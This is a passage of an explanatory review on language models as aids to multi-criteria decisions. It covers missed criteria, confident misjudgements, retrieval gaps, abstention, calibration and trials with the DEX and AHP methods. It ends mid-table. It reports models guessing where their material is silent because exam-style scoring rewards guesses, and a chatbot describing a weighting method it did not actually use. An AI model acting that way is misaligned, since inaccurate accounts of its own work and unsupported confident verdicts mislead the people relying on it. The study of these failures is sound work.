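# Language models as support for multi-criteria decisions: missed decision points, confident errors and human review

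## How a language model supports a decision with several criteria

A multi-criteria decision is a choice among options that people judge on several criteria, which can conflict. A cheaper flat, for example, may be further from work. Public bodies compare road routes, bids and policies using formal methods known as multi-criteria decision analysis. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this work. A user can ask a model which criteria matter, how much each should count, how each option performs, or which option to take. People ask such questions about treatment plans, contracts, legal research and planning.

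When a language model compares options on several criteria, it can leave out a point the decision depends on, or include the point and get it wrong. In both cases, the reader sees a full table and a firm recommendation.

### The stages of the decision

Manuals divide the process into different numbers of steps, but the order barely varies. The British government's 2009 manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, has eight steps. In May 2024 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero replaced it with *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which has five. Someone first defines the purpose of the decision and the available options, then lists the criteria. The next steps are to describe each option on each criterion and convert the descriptions into scores on a common scale. Each criterion also gets a weight, which sets how much it counts in the overall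 score. A formula combines the scores and weights, and the analyst explains the result and tests how far it depends on doubtful inputs (sensitivity analysis).

The list of criteria should be questioned more than it usually is, because every later step relies on it. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives six to twenty as the typical number of criteria, though a decision such as where to site a nuclear waste facility can have a hundred or more, and it tells the team to ask whether it has overlooked any major category of performance. The department's 2024 guidance treats it as essential to validate the list with experts and stakeholders before any scoring. Criteria are one kind of decision point, which is any criterion, fact or condition that somebody must settle before the decision is sound.

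The usual formula is the weighted sum:

V = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + (w₃ × v₃) + …

Each v is the option's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The option with the highest V ranks first.

A weighted sum is easy to misuse. The UK Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), warns against setting weights by how important a criterion sounds. Each weight should reflect the swing, meaning how much the gap between the worst and best option on that criterion matters. For example, safety should carry little weight when a family is choosing between cars that are about equally safe. The formula also assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. If a stakeholder answers "it depends" when asked for a preference, that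 assumption has probably failed. The formula also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. If a low price should never make up for a dangerous building, the team can set a minimum safety score and reject any option below it before adding up the scores.

Small changes in the inputs can change which option scores highest. In the department's example, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. If the second criterion gains ten percentage points of weight, five each from the first and fourth, C leads by 83 to 82.5.

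### Where a model enters

People can use a model at any stage of a decision, or at all of them. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts give the model only a question and a set of alternatives. The model then names three to five criteria, weights them, scores the alternatives, calculates the totals and picks the best alternative.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek on each stage of the process, using a fictional buyer who wanted an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000. The researchers rated the list of criteria as the chatbots' most valuable contribution. The chatbots produced it in about a minute, which could save days or weeks of work, though the user still had to check it. They were also good at finding real cars and filling in their data,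 although some of the data was out of date.

Preferences were harder, because a model's suggestions generalise from the many sources in its training data and this particular buyer may want something else. The same difficulty arises in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), where ChatGPT stood in for four kinds of specialist to set weights for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training. The paper treats these weights as illustrative until wider consultation with experts confirms them.

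The chatbots did worst at scoring options and combining the results. When Bohanec and colleagues asked ChatGPT how it had ranked the cars, it described a weighted average of numerical scores, although a method based on decision rules had already been chosen in that session. In another session, it wrote out a six-term weighted sum and gave the answer as 3.15 instead of 3.2. The researchers used chatbots from mid-2025 and relied on their own expert judgment to assess the sessions, without systematic repeats. A spreadsheet would prevent the arithmetic error but would not add a criterion that nobody had entered.

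*ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) gives a rough measurement of how complete a language model's objectives are. Simon and Siebert asked the model for objectives in six decision settings where experienced analysts had already published a careful set, then rated the model's sets from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Individual objectives did well, with a median rating of 6.25 for being understandable, but the median for completeness was only 2.75. For the evacuation of large buildings, the model produced twenty objectives and still left out the risk to responders and the effect on friends and relatives. The scores come from GPT-4o Mini, a small and now old model, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

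A model's omissions should be compared with those of real people, who also miss criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people deciding for themselves left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. This is a good argument for using a model as a second source of criteria, but an unaided person who is the only check on the model's list may also miss what it leaves out.

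### What the model answers from

A model draws on what it learned in training and on its reference material, meaning the documents, guidelines or records that a user supplies or the system looks up. For a decision about where to put a clinic, this material might be land prices, bus timetables, a staffing survey and the planning file.

When the system looks up the documents itself, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers from Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University proposed it in May 2020, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes its two parts as a retriever and a generator. Software first cuts the documents into short passages and indexes them. For each question, the retriever searches the index and returns related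 passages. The generator, usually a language model, then uses those passages to answer the question.

The arrangement ties the answer to documents that a reader can open, but it also creates two places where a fact can be lost. The collection may not contain the flood map, or it may contain the map but the search may return other passages. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) notes that a retriever is not guaranteed to find every relevant passage. The generator cannot distinguish the two cases, because the fact is missing from its input in both.

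The material often covers only part of a question, so Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scores each part of an answer separately. Withholding an answer counts as correct for any part the material does not cover. A statement the material does not support counts as an unsupported claim, even if it is true.

### Two clinic sites

Suppose a city has to choose between two sites for a clinic. It asks a model to compare them, and the model proposes three criteria: cost, travel time for patients, and ease of staffing. Scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is always better, so an 8 on cost means cheap. (The Government Analysis Function would keep cost out of the weighted sum and set it against the benefits afterwards. Leaving it in keeps the arithmetic short.)

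| Criterion | Weight with three criteria | Weight with flood risk added | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.40 | 0.32 | 8 | 6 |
| Travel time | 0.35 | 0.28 | 7 | 7 |
| Staffing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 6 | 8 |
| Flood risk | none | 0.20 | 2 | 8 |

With three criteria, site A's weighted total is (0.40 × 8) + (0.35 × 7) + (0.25 × 6) = 7.15, and site B's is (0.40 × 6) + (0.35 × 7) + (0.25 × 8) = 6.85. Site A scores higher, and every number in the calculation is correct.

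But site A lies on a flood plain. If flood risk gets a weight of 0.20, the other weights are multiplied by 0.8 so that all the weights still add up to 1. Site A scores 2 on flood risk and site B scores 8. Site B then leads by 0.96, with a total of (0.8 × 6.85) + (0.20 × 8) = 7.08 against (0.8 × 7.15) + (0.20 × 2) = 6.12 for site A.

The flood weight of 0.20 is a judgement, and someone at the city might call it too high, but even a weight of one-twentieth would put B ahead of A. For any flood weight w, A's lead over B is 0.30 × (1 − w) − 6w, or 0.30 − 6.30w. The lead falls to zero at w = 0.30 / 6.30, or about 0.048, and any higher weight reverses the ranking.

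The reason is that site B is six points safer from flooding. If it were only one point safer, flood risk would need a weight of about 0.23 to change the result, and if the sites were equally safe, no weight below 1 would change it. A missing criterion matters when the options differ on it, and nobody can see whether they do while it is missing.

Now suppose the model includes flood risk at the same weight of 0.20 but wrongly scores site A at 9, perhaps because it read the map for a neighbouring street. Site A then totals (0.8 × 7.15) + (0.20 × 9) = 7.52 against 7.08 and wins again. Its lead is now 0.44, up from 0.30 when flood risk was left out, so the wrong answer looks more secure.

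### Different errors, different checks

The first clinic table has a coverage gap, which is a decision point that the reference material or the model's output does not address. The last version has a misjudgement, which is a wrong assessment of a decision point that the output does address. Both errors lead the city to choose the flood plain.

To find the coverage gap, a reviewer needs a list of decision points from somewhere other than the table, such as a checklist, an engineer, or the files on the last clinic. Checking each statement against its source will not reveal the gap, because every statement in the three-criterion table is true. The list will not expose the misjudgement, because flood risk is in the table with a weight and a score, so the reviewer ticks it off. To catch the false 9, someone has to open the flood map and score the site again.

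Sensitivity analysis is of limited help here, though varying the scores is more useful than varying the weights. Varying the weights in the three-criterion table shows that B wins if staffing outweighs cost, which would lead the city to debate nurse staffing. With the false flood score of 9 in place, no flood weight puts B ahead. Varying the scores shows that, at a flood weight of 0.20, site A needs a flood score above 6.8 to win, so a busy reviewer can check that score first.

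Real purchases show the same pattern. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model's criteria with the topics in customer reviews. A procurement executive used it to choose printers for a remote team. The model, GPT-5.2, proposed fifteen detailed criteria, which matched 59.1% of the review passages. The unmatched passages included a dense cluster about clogged and failing printheads. When the executive added printhead reliability as a criterion, the second-placed printer moved into first place.

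The hotel case is less clear-cut. A management professor choosing a Paris hotel for a business trip found that four criteria, including distance to meetings, had no matching reviews, and deleted them as "hallucinated criteria". But distance to meetings plausibly matters on a business trip. If it does, the reviews failed to cover a relevant criterion, and deleting it left it out of the decision model too, where the omission is harder to notice.

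Advice contains an omission when it leaves out something it should recommend, and a commission when it recommends something it should not. For example, wrongly recommending that the city buy site A is a commission, and failing to recommend a flood survey before the purchase is an omission. A coverage gap or a misjudgement can cause either error, so a count of bad recommendations does not by itself show where the analysis went wrong.

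Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict on a point or passing it to a person. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* quotes a 2023 IBM talk by Marina Danilevsky, according to which a model should say it does not know when its data store cannot reliably answer the question. For the clinic, a good abstention would leave A's flood score blank and add that A wins only if the score is above 6.8. Abstention guards against misjudgements and gaps in the reference material, but it does not help with a criterion missing from the list, because a model can leave a cell blank only if the table has a row for it.

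Human review means that a person checks the model's output, with the power to change it, before it takes effect. Signing off on a contract after it has been sent does not count, and neither does commenting on the output without the power to change it. The Government Analysis Function asks for a reviewer who is independent of the programme behind the decision, especially when the consequences are serious. For the clinic, that reviewer would need a separate list of criteria and time to check the flood map.

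Several kinds of evidence bear on how often models make these errors and how often anyone catches them. Theory explains why a model gives a verdict on points its material doesn't cover. Trials in formal decision methods and experiments that withhold a known fact show what models do under controlled conditions, while tests against a reference list count the points models miss or get wrong. Expert reviews and case reports come from real clinics and public offices. Other studies measure whether human readers notice the errors, and audits of automated checkers measure whether a second model does.

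## Theory: why a model gives a verdict where its material is silent

A model that compares two clinic sites without a flood map can leave the flood score blank or write down a plausible number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers train and grade models encourages them to supply the number. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature* and adds an experiment. Both papers are about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Most of their examples are factual questions, such as a stranger's birthday, but a model filling in a decision table faces the same choice between guessing and abstaining.

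### Why a guess scores better than a blank

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from some correction terms, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate when it sorts statements this way.

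Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a classifier can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The flood history of one street is a similar fact, because it may appear in only one set of council minutes.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, as pretraining encourages. It therefore applies to base models, which have had no further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" for every question that neither could answer.

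Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to exam-style scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than a blank. They checked ten widely used tests of language models and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave little.

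They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, though it made more than three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.08 of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first.

### The price of a wrong verdict

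The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile when p is above 0.50. With a penalty of 3 points, p must be above 0.75, and with a penalty of 9, above 0.90. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to print the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it as a student would.

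An organisation can use the same calculation to decide when to accept a model's verdict and when to send it to a person. An unnecessary review, which only confirms a correct verdict, is assigned a loss of 1, and a wrong verdict that nobody reviews is assigned a loss of k. If p is the probability that the verdict is correct, the expected loss is k × (1 − p) from accepting it and p from reviewing it. Accepting has the lower expected loss only when p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for k = 1, 0.83 for k = 5 and 0.91 for k = 10. An engineer's visit costs far less than a flooded clinic, so the city might set k at 100 and accept a flood score only when p is above 0.99.

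This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, a review prevents only half the loss, and the threshold for k = 10 drops from 0.91 to 0.83. So the worse the reviewers are, the fewer reviews the formula produces. The arithmetic is right, but a city would be wrong to follow it without first trying to improve its reviews, especially as automation bias (accepting a machine's advice without enough checking) is one reason reviewers miss errors.

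In these formulas, p is the actual chance that the verdict is right, but a model gives only an estimate of it. The estimates are calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model reports 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time. At k = 10 its verdicts pass the threshold, but the average loss per verdict is 2.0 if they are accepted and 0.8 if they are reviewed.

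Calibration is also an average over many cases, so a model can be well calibrated over a thousand decision points and badly overconfident on the fifty that its documents don't cover, if it is slightly underconfident on the others. Good calibration doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

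### Answering fewer questions to make fewer errors

Using a confidence threshold to decide which cases to answer is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on trading errors against refusals. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk if answers with higher confidence scores are more often correct.

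A model's risk (its error rate on the questions it answers) and its coverage (the share of questions it answers) mean little separately. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall, but the second gives far more right ones. To find out which is better at choosing when to abstain, they would compare the two models' risk at the same coverage, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy on its most confident 5%.

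Which of the two a user should prefer depends on the cost of errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for the value of a system at threshold t, with constant abstention worth zero:

value = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

At k = 5, the bolder model is worth 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.833) = 0.053 per question and the cautious one only 0.008. At k = 10, the bolder model is worth −0.007, so abstaining on every question would be better, while the cautious one is still worth 0.004. A hospital and a travel agency could reasonably choose different models from the same test results.

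A confidence score that works on one kind of question may help little with another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-7B, on checking its own answers. On a science exam, the self-check let the model answer 46% of questions at a 10% error rate, compared with under 1% for a simpler score based on average word probabilities. On a test of common misconceptions, the gain was modest, and another simple score did better than the self-check. An office that sets its threshold on routine contracts should retest it before using it on unusual ones.

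### Confidence over a closed list

Decision tools often require a model to choose from a fixed list. The model's probabilities over the list add up to 1, whether or not the right answer is on it. Suppose a model has to choose which law governs a contract, and the list omits the most likely answer, which would have had a probability of 0.70. If the remaining options keep the same proportions, each of their probabilities is divided by 0.30, their original total.

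| Governing law | Full list | List without English law |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | not offered |
| Scots | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Irish | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| French | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Scots law now passes the threshold for k = 1, although the chance that it governs the contract is still 0.20. If Scots law had started at 0.28 and the other two at 0.01 each, it would have risen to 0.93 and passed even the threshold for k = 10.

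The 0.67 is the probability that Scots law is the right answer if the right answer is one of these three. Multiplying it by the probability that the list contains the right answer, here 0.30, gives the original 0.20. A reader cannot work out the 0.30 from the three displayed probabilities.

Current systems behave much like this. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each item on a list instead of writing text. Some lists had several correct items. When the most probable correct item was removed, simple rescaling predicted the average new probability of the next correct one with an error of 0.01 to 0.13. On lists with no correct item, two of the systems, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every time, with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

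The obvious fix is to offer "none of the above", but early models used that option badly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), adding it made both accuracy and calibration worse. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with "none of the above", and every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored below 50%. Newer models may well do better, but the form's designer still has to include the option.

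A further problem is that probabilities across a list of criteria must sum to 1, even when several criteria matter. Answering one of Munot's questions, about which of two tennis players was older, required two passages, each giving one player's date of birth. All three systems gave one passage a probability over 0.90 and the other under 0.10. A relevant item can therefore get a low probability. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each item removes the shared total, but Munot found those probabilities poorly calibrated in the middle of the range.

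The weights in a weighted sum hide omissions in the same way. The clinic's weights added up to 1 whether or not the table included flood risk.

### Whether the material can settle the question

Before accepting a model's verdict, a reviewer can check its documents as well as its confidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, defines material as sufficient for a question if it contains enough to support a definite, plausible answer, and as insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

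Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be used on live cases. Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply it to 115 difficult examples, and the model's labels agreed with human labels 93% of the time. A planning file that mentions only a nearby river is insufficient for a flood score. An outdated map that shows site A as dry is sufficient, but sufficient material can still be wrong, and the resulting score may be badly off.

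A model that abstained whenever its material was insufficient would lose many right answers, because the models that Joren and colleagues tested were correct in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the model had learned the missing fact in training. Such answers are useful in a quiz, but in a contract review they are unsupported claims, and the reader cannot tell the remembered facts from the lucky guesses.

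Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10%, although the label added nothing in one pairing of model and test. They also found that models abstained less when given documents to read, even though the documents were often insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from abstaining on every question to abstaining on 18.6%. The researchers suspect that any context makes a model more confident. The percentages are out of date because the models are from 2024, but the definition of sufficiency still applies.

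Like abstention, the sufficiency test needs a question to start from, so it cannot reveal a criterion that nobody has put on the list.

### Would better scoring change anything?

A scoring rule can be correct in theory but have no effect in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier attempt that used exactly the penalty t/(1 − t), with the confidence target t stated in the prompt. The trained model made about the same number of errors whatever the target was.

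He and colleagues traced the cause to a common training algorithm. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The division turns their scores into −1 and +1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

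Without that division, and with the largest penalties scaled down, the training worked. As the target accuracy rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On SimpleQA questions, where the model mostly lacked the facts, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. This is discouraging for decision support, where missing facts are the main concern.

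Another option is to decide outside the model whether to give an answer. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then used a separate confidence score to withhold doubtful answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one had an error rate on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, which trains the model itself to abstain. The threshold on the confidence score is also easier to adjust, since retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed how often it answered.

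Telling a model the penalty for errors helps somewhat. In the *Nature* experiment, four leading models from 2025 abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained is a deliberate simplification. A treatment plan, for example, may contain thirty claims, each with different consequences if wrong.

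More capable models will leave fewer blanks to fill, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. These proofs don't show how often a working system meets such a question and guesses. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The birthday result gives a minimum error rate for a base model answering from memory, whereas a city planner uses a model with further training, a search tool and the city's own files. To find that system's error rate, someone has to test it on real decisions and count the errors.

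## Trials of language models in formal multi-criteria methods

Formal decision methods make a model's errors easier to find because they split a decision into steps that a reader can check one at a time. Several recent trials use either DEX (Decision EXpert), which works with words and rules, or the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which works with numbers.

### Decision tables and pairwise comparisons

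In DEX, the analyst describes each option with attributes such as "rent: high, medium or low" and arranges the attributes in a tree. Wherever branches meet, a decision table gives the combined verdict. Someone choosing a flat might write this one:

| Rent | Long commute | Short commute |
|---|---|---|
| High | poor | poor |
| Medium | poor | acceptable |
| Low | acceptable | good |

The verdict is then an input to another table higher up the tree, perhaps together with the condition of the flat. A sound table is complete, with a verdict for all six combinations, and consistent, meaning that a lower rent or a shorter commute never makes the verdict worse. The top row is a veto, since a flat with a high rent is rejected however short the commute. The drawback is size, because a table for three attributes with four values each needs 64 verdicts.

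AHP produces weights for a weighted sum. The user compares criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a printer buyer judges reliability twice as important as running cost, and running cost three times as important as speed. Reliability should then be six times as important as speed, which gives weights of 0.60 for reliability, 0.30 for running cost and 0.10 for speed. If the buyer instead calls reliability only twice as important as speed, the three judgements conflict, and the usual averaging gives weights of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17.

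A consistency ratio (CR) measures the conflict. The appendix to *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* sets it out:

CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is calculated from the comparisons and equals n when they agree perfectly. RI is the typical result for random comparisons, 0.58 for three criteria. The buyer's conflicting judgements give λ = 3.14 and a ratio of about 0.12, just over the usual limit of 0.1.

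The ratio measures only whether the comparisons agree with one another. A buyer who got every comparison backwards would still score a perfect 0. Removing a criterion from a perfectly consistent set leaves the rest perfectly consistent, so the check could not have revealed that flood risk was missing in the clinic example.

### Buying a car in eight stages

In their electric-car trial, Bohanec and colleagues used ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 throughout a whole DEX analysis. The researchers have used the method for decades, and they tried chatbots on it repeatedly over six months, sometimes with students. Their published examples come from two parallel sessions on June 6, 2025.

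| Stage | What the chatbots did | The researchers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| List criteria | Produced long, organised lists (DeepSeek's had eight groups) | Highly recommended |
| Define value scales | Did well once told to keep scales short and ordered from bad to good | Use with caution |
| Build the tree | Matched the best university students, though DeepSeek needed extra instructions | Use with caution |
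| Write decision tables | Wrote valid single tables but could not keep a full set stable | Brainstorming only |
| Find options | Found real cars and prices, some out of date | Recommended once the tree exists |
| Evaluate options | Rated four cars good and one adequate | Not recommended |
| Explain the result | Gave a convincing account of a different method | Drafting only |
| Test changes | Gave useful answers, often with errors of method | Not recommended |

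Problems start with the decision tables. ChatGPT's tree needed 20 of them, one for each point where branches met, and Bohanec and colleagues warn that a chatbot's tables can change unpredictably even when each has a name. Their own illustrations include a small example. The tree divides the net price into five bands, the last being over €35,000, but the table for purchase cost has only four, though the researchers call it complete. The missing band did no harm here because the buyer's limit was €35,000, but nothing in the table shows that it is missing.

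The switch from rules to weights, described earlier, had further problems. ChatGPT's explanation mentioned only three of the 20 rule tables. It said it had combined everything above them with "simple equal weights", but the weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It also rated one car "adequate–good" on capability, which is not a value on its own four-step scale. Despite these errors, the summary table looked like one a decision analyst would normally produce.

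Some of the later answers were still useful. When asked what would make the Fiat 500e a good car, ChatGPT proposed a longer body, roof rails and faster charging. A buyer cannot lengthen the car, but the answer shows which attributes counted against it.

Bohanec and colleagues suggest building the tree in a chatbot and doing the rest in DEXiWin, a program made for the method. The chatbots could not write the tree to a file that DEXiWin could read when given either a plain request or a sample file to copy. They succeeded only when the researchers supplied a formal description of the file's structure, and a script still had to convert the result. Bohanec wrote the DEXiWin manual and so has an interest in recommending the program, but any program that stores the rules and applies them unchanged would solve the same problem.

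The trial does not provide an error rate, because the researchers judged the output themselves and did not count how often each error occurred. The buyer was imaginary, so the output also could not be checked against real preferences. Newer models may well handle 20 tables without mixing them up, but there is no figure from 2025 to compare them with.

### Weights from simulated stakeholders

A public body often needs criteria weights from people who want different things, and asking them is slow. Some researchers therefore prompt models to answer as the stakeholders. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step audit of the results. The auditor collects the models' preferences, checks whether they respond to the right things, turns them into a range of plausible weights, and tests whether the decision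 changes within that range.

The researchers first tried the audit on an outpatient clinic. For step one, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler. In each role, it rated on a scale from 1 to 9 the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. The researchers wrote ten clinic descriptions, altered them to show longer waits or more overtime, and also ran a version with no description.

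The first results of step two were good. Longer waits in the description raised the rating for waiting by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and a later hour and more overtime raised the overtime rating by 1.7 to 3.0 points. In all 12 combinations of role and condition, each role also put more relative weight on its own concern than the other two roles did.

Then the simulated stakeholders discussed their ratings for three rounds, and most of the differences between roles disappeared.

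| Procedure | Role difference clear | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula has a perfect record because it moves every rating 35% of the way towards the group average in each round, which keeps the ratings in the same order. The result of the discussions is more worrying, because a hospital might set up such a panel precisely to hear the patients' side, and the final weights might no longer reflect it.

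In the high-overtime condition, the roles' weights ended up about twice as far apart as at the start, so the roles did not simply compromise. Discussion also made the ratings less responsive to the clinic's situation. When waits were longer, the waiting rating rose by an average of 0.59 points before discussion, 0.29 after an exchange of ratings and 0.19 after an exchange of arguments. In the last two rounds, about 96% of valid arguments cited another role's argument. Only 9% of the arguments in the long-wait condition cited the waiting time.

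In step three, Boresta and colleagues took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each weight. In step four, they used these ranges to schedule seven patients in a five-hour session. They did one calculation with the average weights and another with robust optimisation, which finds the schedule whose worst score within these ranges is as good as possible.

With the high-overtime weights after argument, the average-weight schedule has 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The robust schedule has 23, 25 and 16. The weights are 0.405, 0.178 and 0.418, and the scales are 120 minutes for waiting and 60 for the other two, so the totals are:

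Average-weight schedule: 0.405 × 50/120 + 0.178 × 15/60 + 0.418 × 6/60 = 0.255

Robust schedule: 0.405 × 23/120 + 0.178 × 25/60 + 0.418 × 16/60 = 0.263

Lower scores are better. The robust schedule is about 3% worse at the average weights, but its worst score over the range is about 4% better. The score differences are small, but patients wait 27 minutes less in total and the provider works ten minutes longer.

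The two calculations chose different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons, so a clinic could not treat the choice of weights as a minor detail. This does not prove the weights wrong, since a panel of real people who disagreed would also produce a wide range.

### Choices that follow the order of the options

A researcher can infer weights from choices instead of asking for ratings. Boresta and colleagues did this with 11 plans for a minor injuries unit in an emergency department, where longer opening hours cut waiting times but use more resources. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, chose between two plans at a time in the role of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. Every pair appeared in both orders.

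The 9B model picked the first plan in 86% to 90% of the test comparisons, depending on the role. It chose the same plan in both orders for 19% to 26% of pairs. The 27B model picked the first plan in 69% to 82% of comparisons and chose the same plan in both orders for 29% to 61% of pairs. If order had no effect, the first plan would be picked about half the time.

Asking the same question again would not have exposed the problem, because the models gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time when the researchers repeated a comparison in the same order. An easy test would also have missed it in the 27B model. In each of five extra pairs, one plan was better on both waiting time and opening hours, and the 27B model always chose that plan, whatever the role or the order. The 9B model chose the worse plan six times out of 30, always when the better one came second.

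Waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of the choices over order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role. For the 9B model as patient or physician, the plausible weights on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, the full possible range.

Robust optimisation chose a different plan from the one chosen using the average weight in five of the six combinations. That average was taken over up to 1,000 simulated refits of the choice data. When the comparison instead used the weight fitted to the models' actual answers, the plans differed in only three combinations, all with the 9B model. The choice of comparison weight matters for the 27B model as operations manager because two plans tie when the weight on waiting is 0.658, which lies between the fitted weight of 0.645 and the average of 0.662.

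All of these are small models from one family, and the emergency experiment ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers did not compare the weights with those of real patients or staff. Stronger models may be less sensitive to order, though order effects also appear in audits of models that judge other models' answers. Anyone using a model to compare options can easily test for order effects by swapping the options.

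### What a consistency check can catch

Comparisons written by language models often fail AHP's consistency check. Wu and colleagues, who built the CritLens tool, had GPT-5.2 write 117 sets of comparisons for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 67 sets (57%) met the consistency ratio limit of 0.1. A repair program then adjusted the others until they all passed.

It is easy to make conflicting judgements pass a consistency check. The printer judgements become perfectly consistent if reliability rises from twice to six times as important as speed, which gives speed a weight of 0.10. They also become consistent if running cost drops to the same importance as speed, which gives speed a weight of 0.25. The repair program gives priority to small changes, but it cannot identify which of the buyer's judgements was wrong.

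People find the comparisons hard as well. For the legal benchmark in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, ten pairs of law students produced 20 sets of criteria and comparisons. The researchers discarded 12 as invalid or inconsistent. This left 60 questions, on matters such as whether a judge's conduct was ethical or which body of law governed a contract.

The researchers gave these questions to four models, first with ordinary prompts and then with several versions of AHP. The table shows the share of correct answers.

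| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
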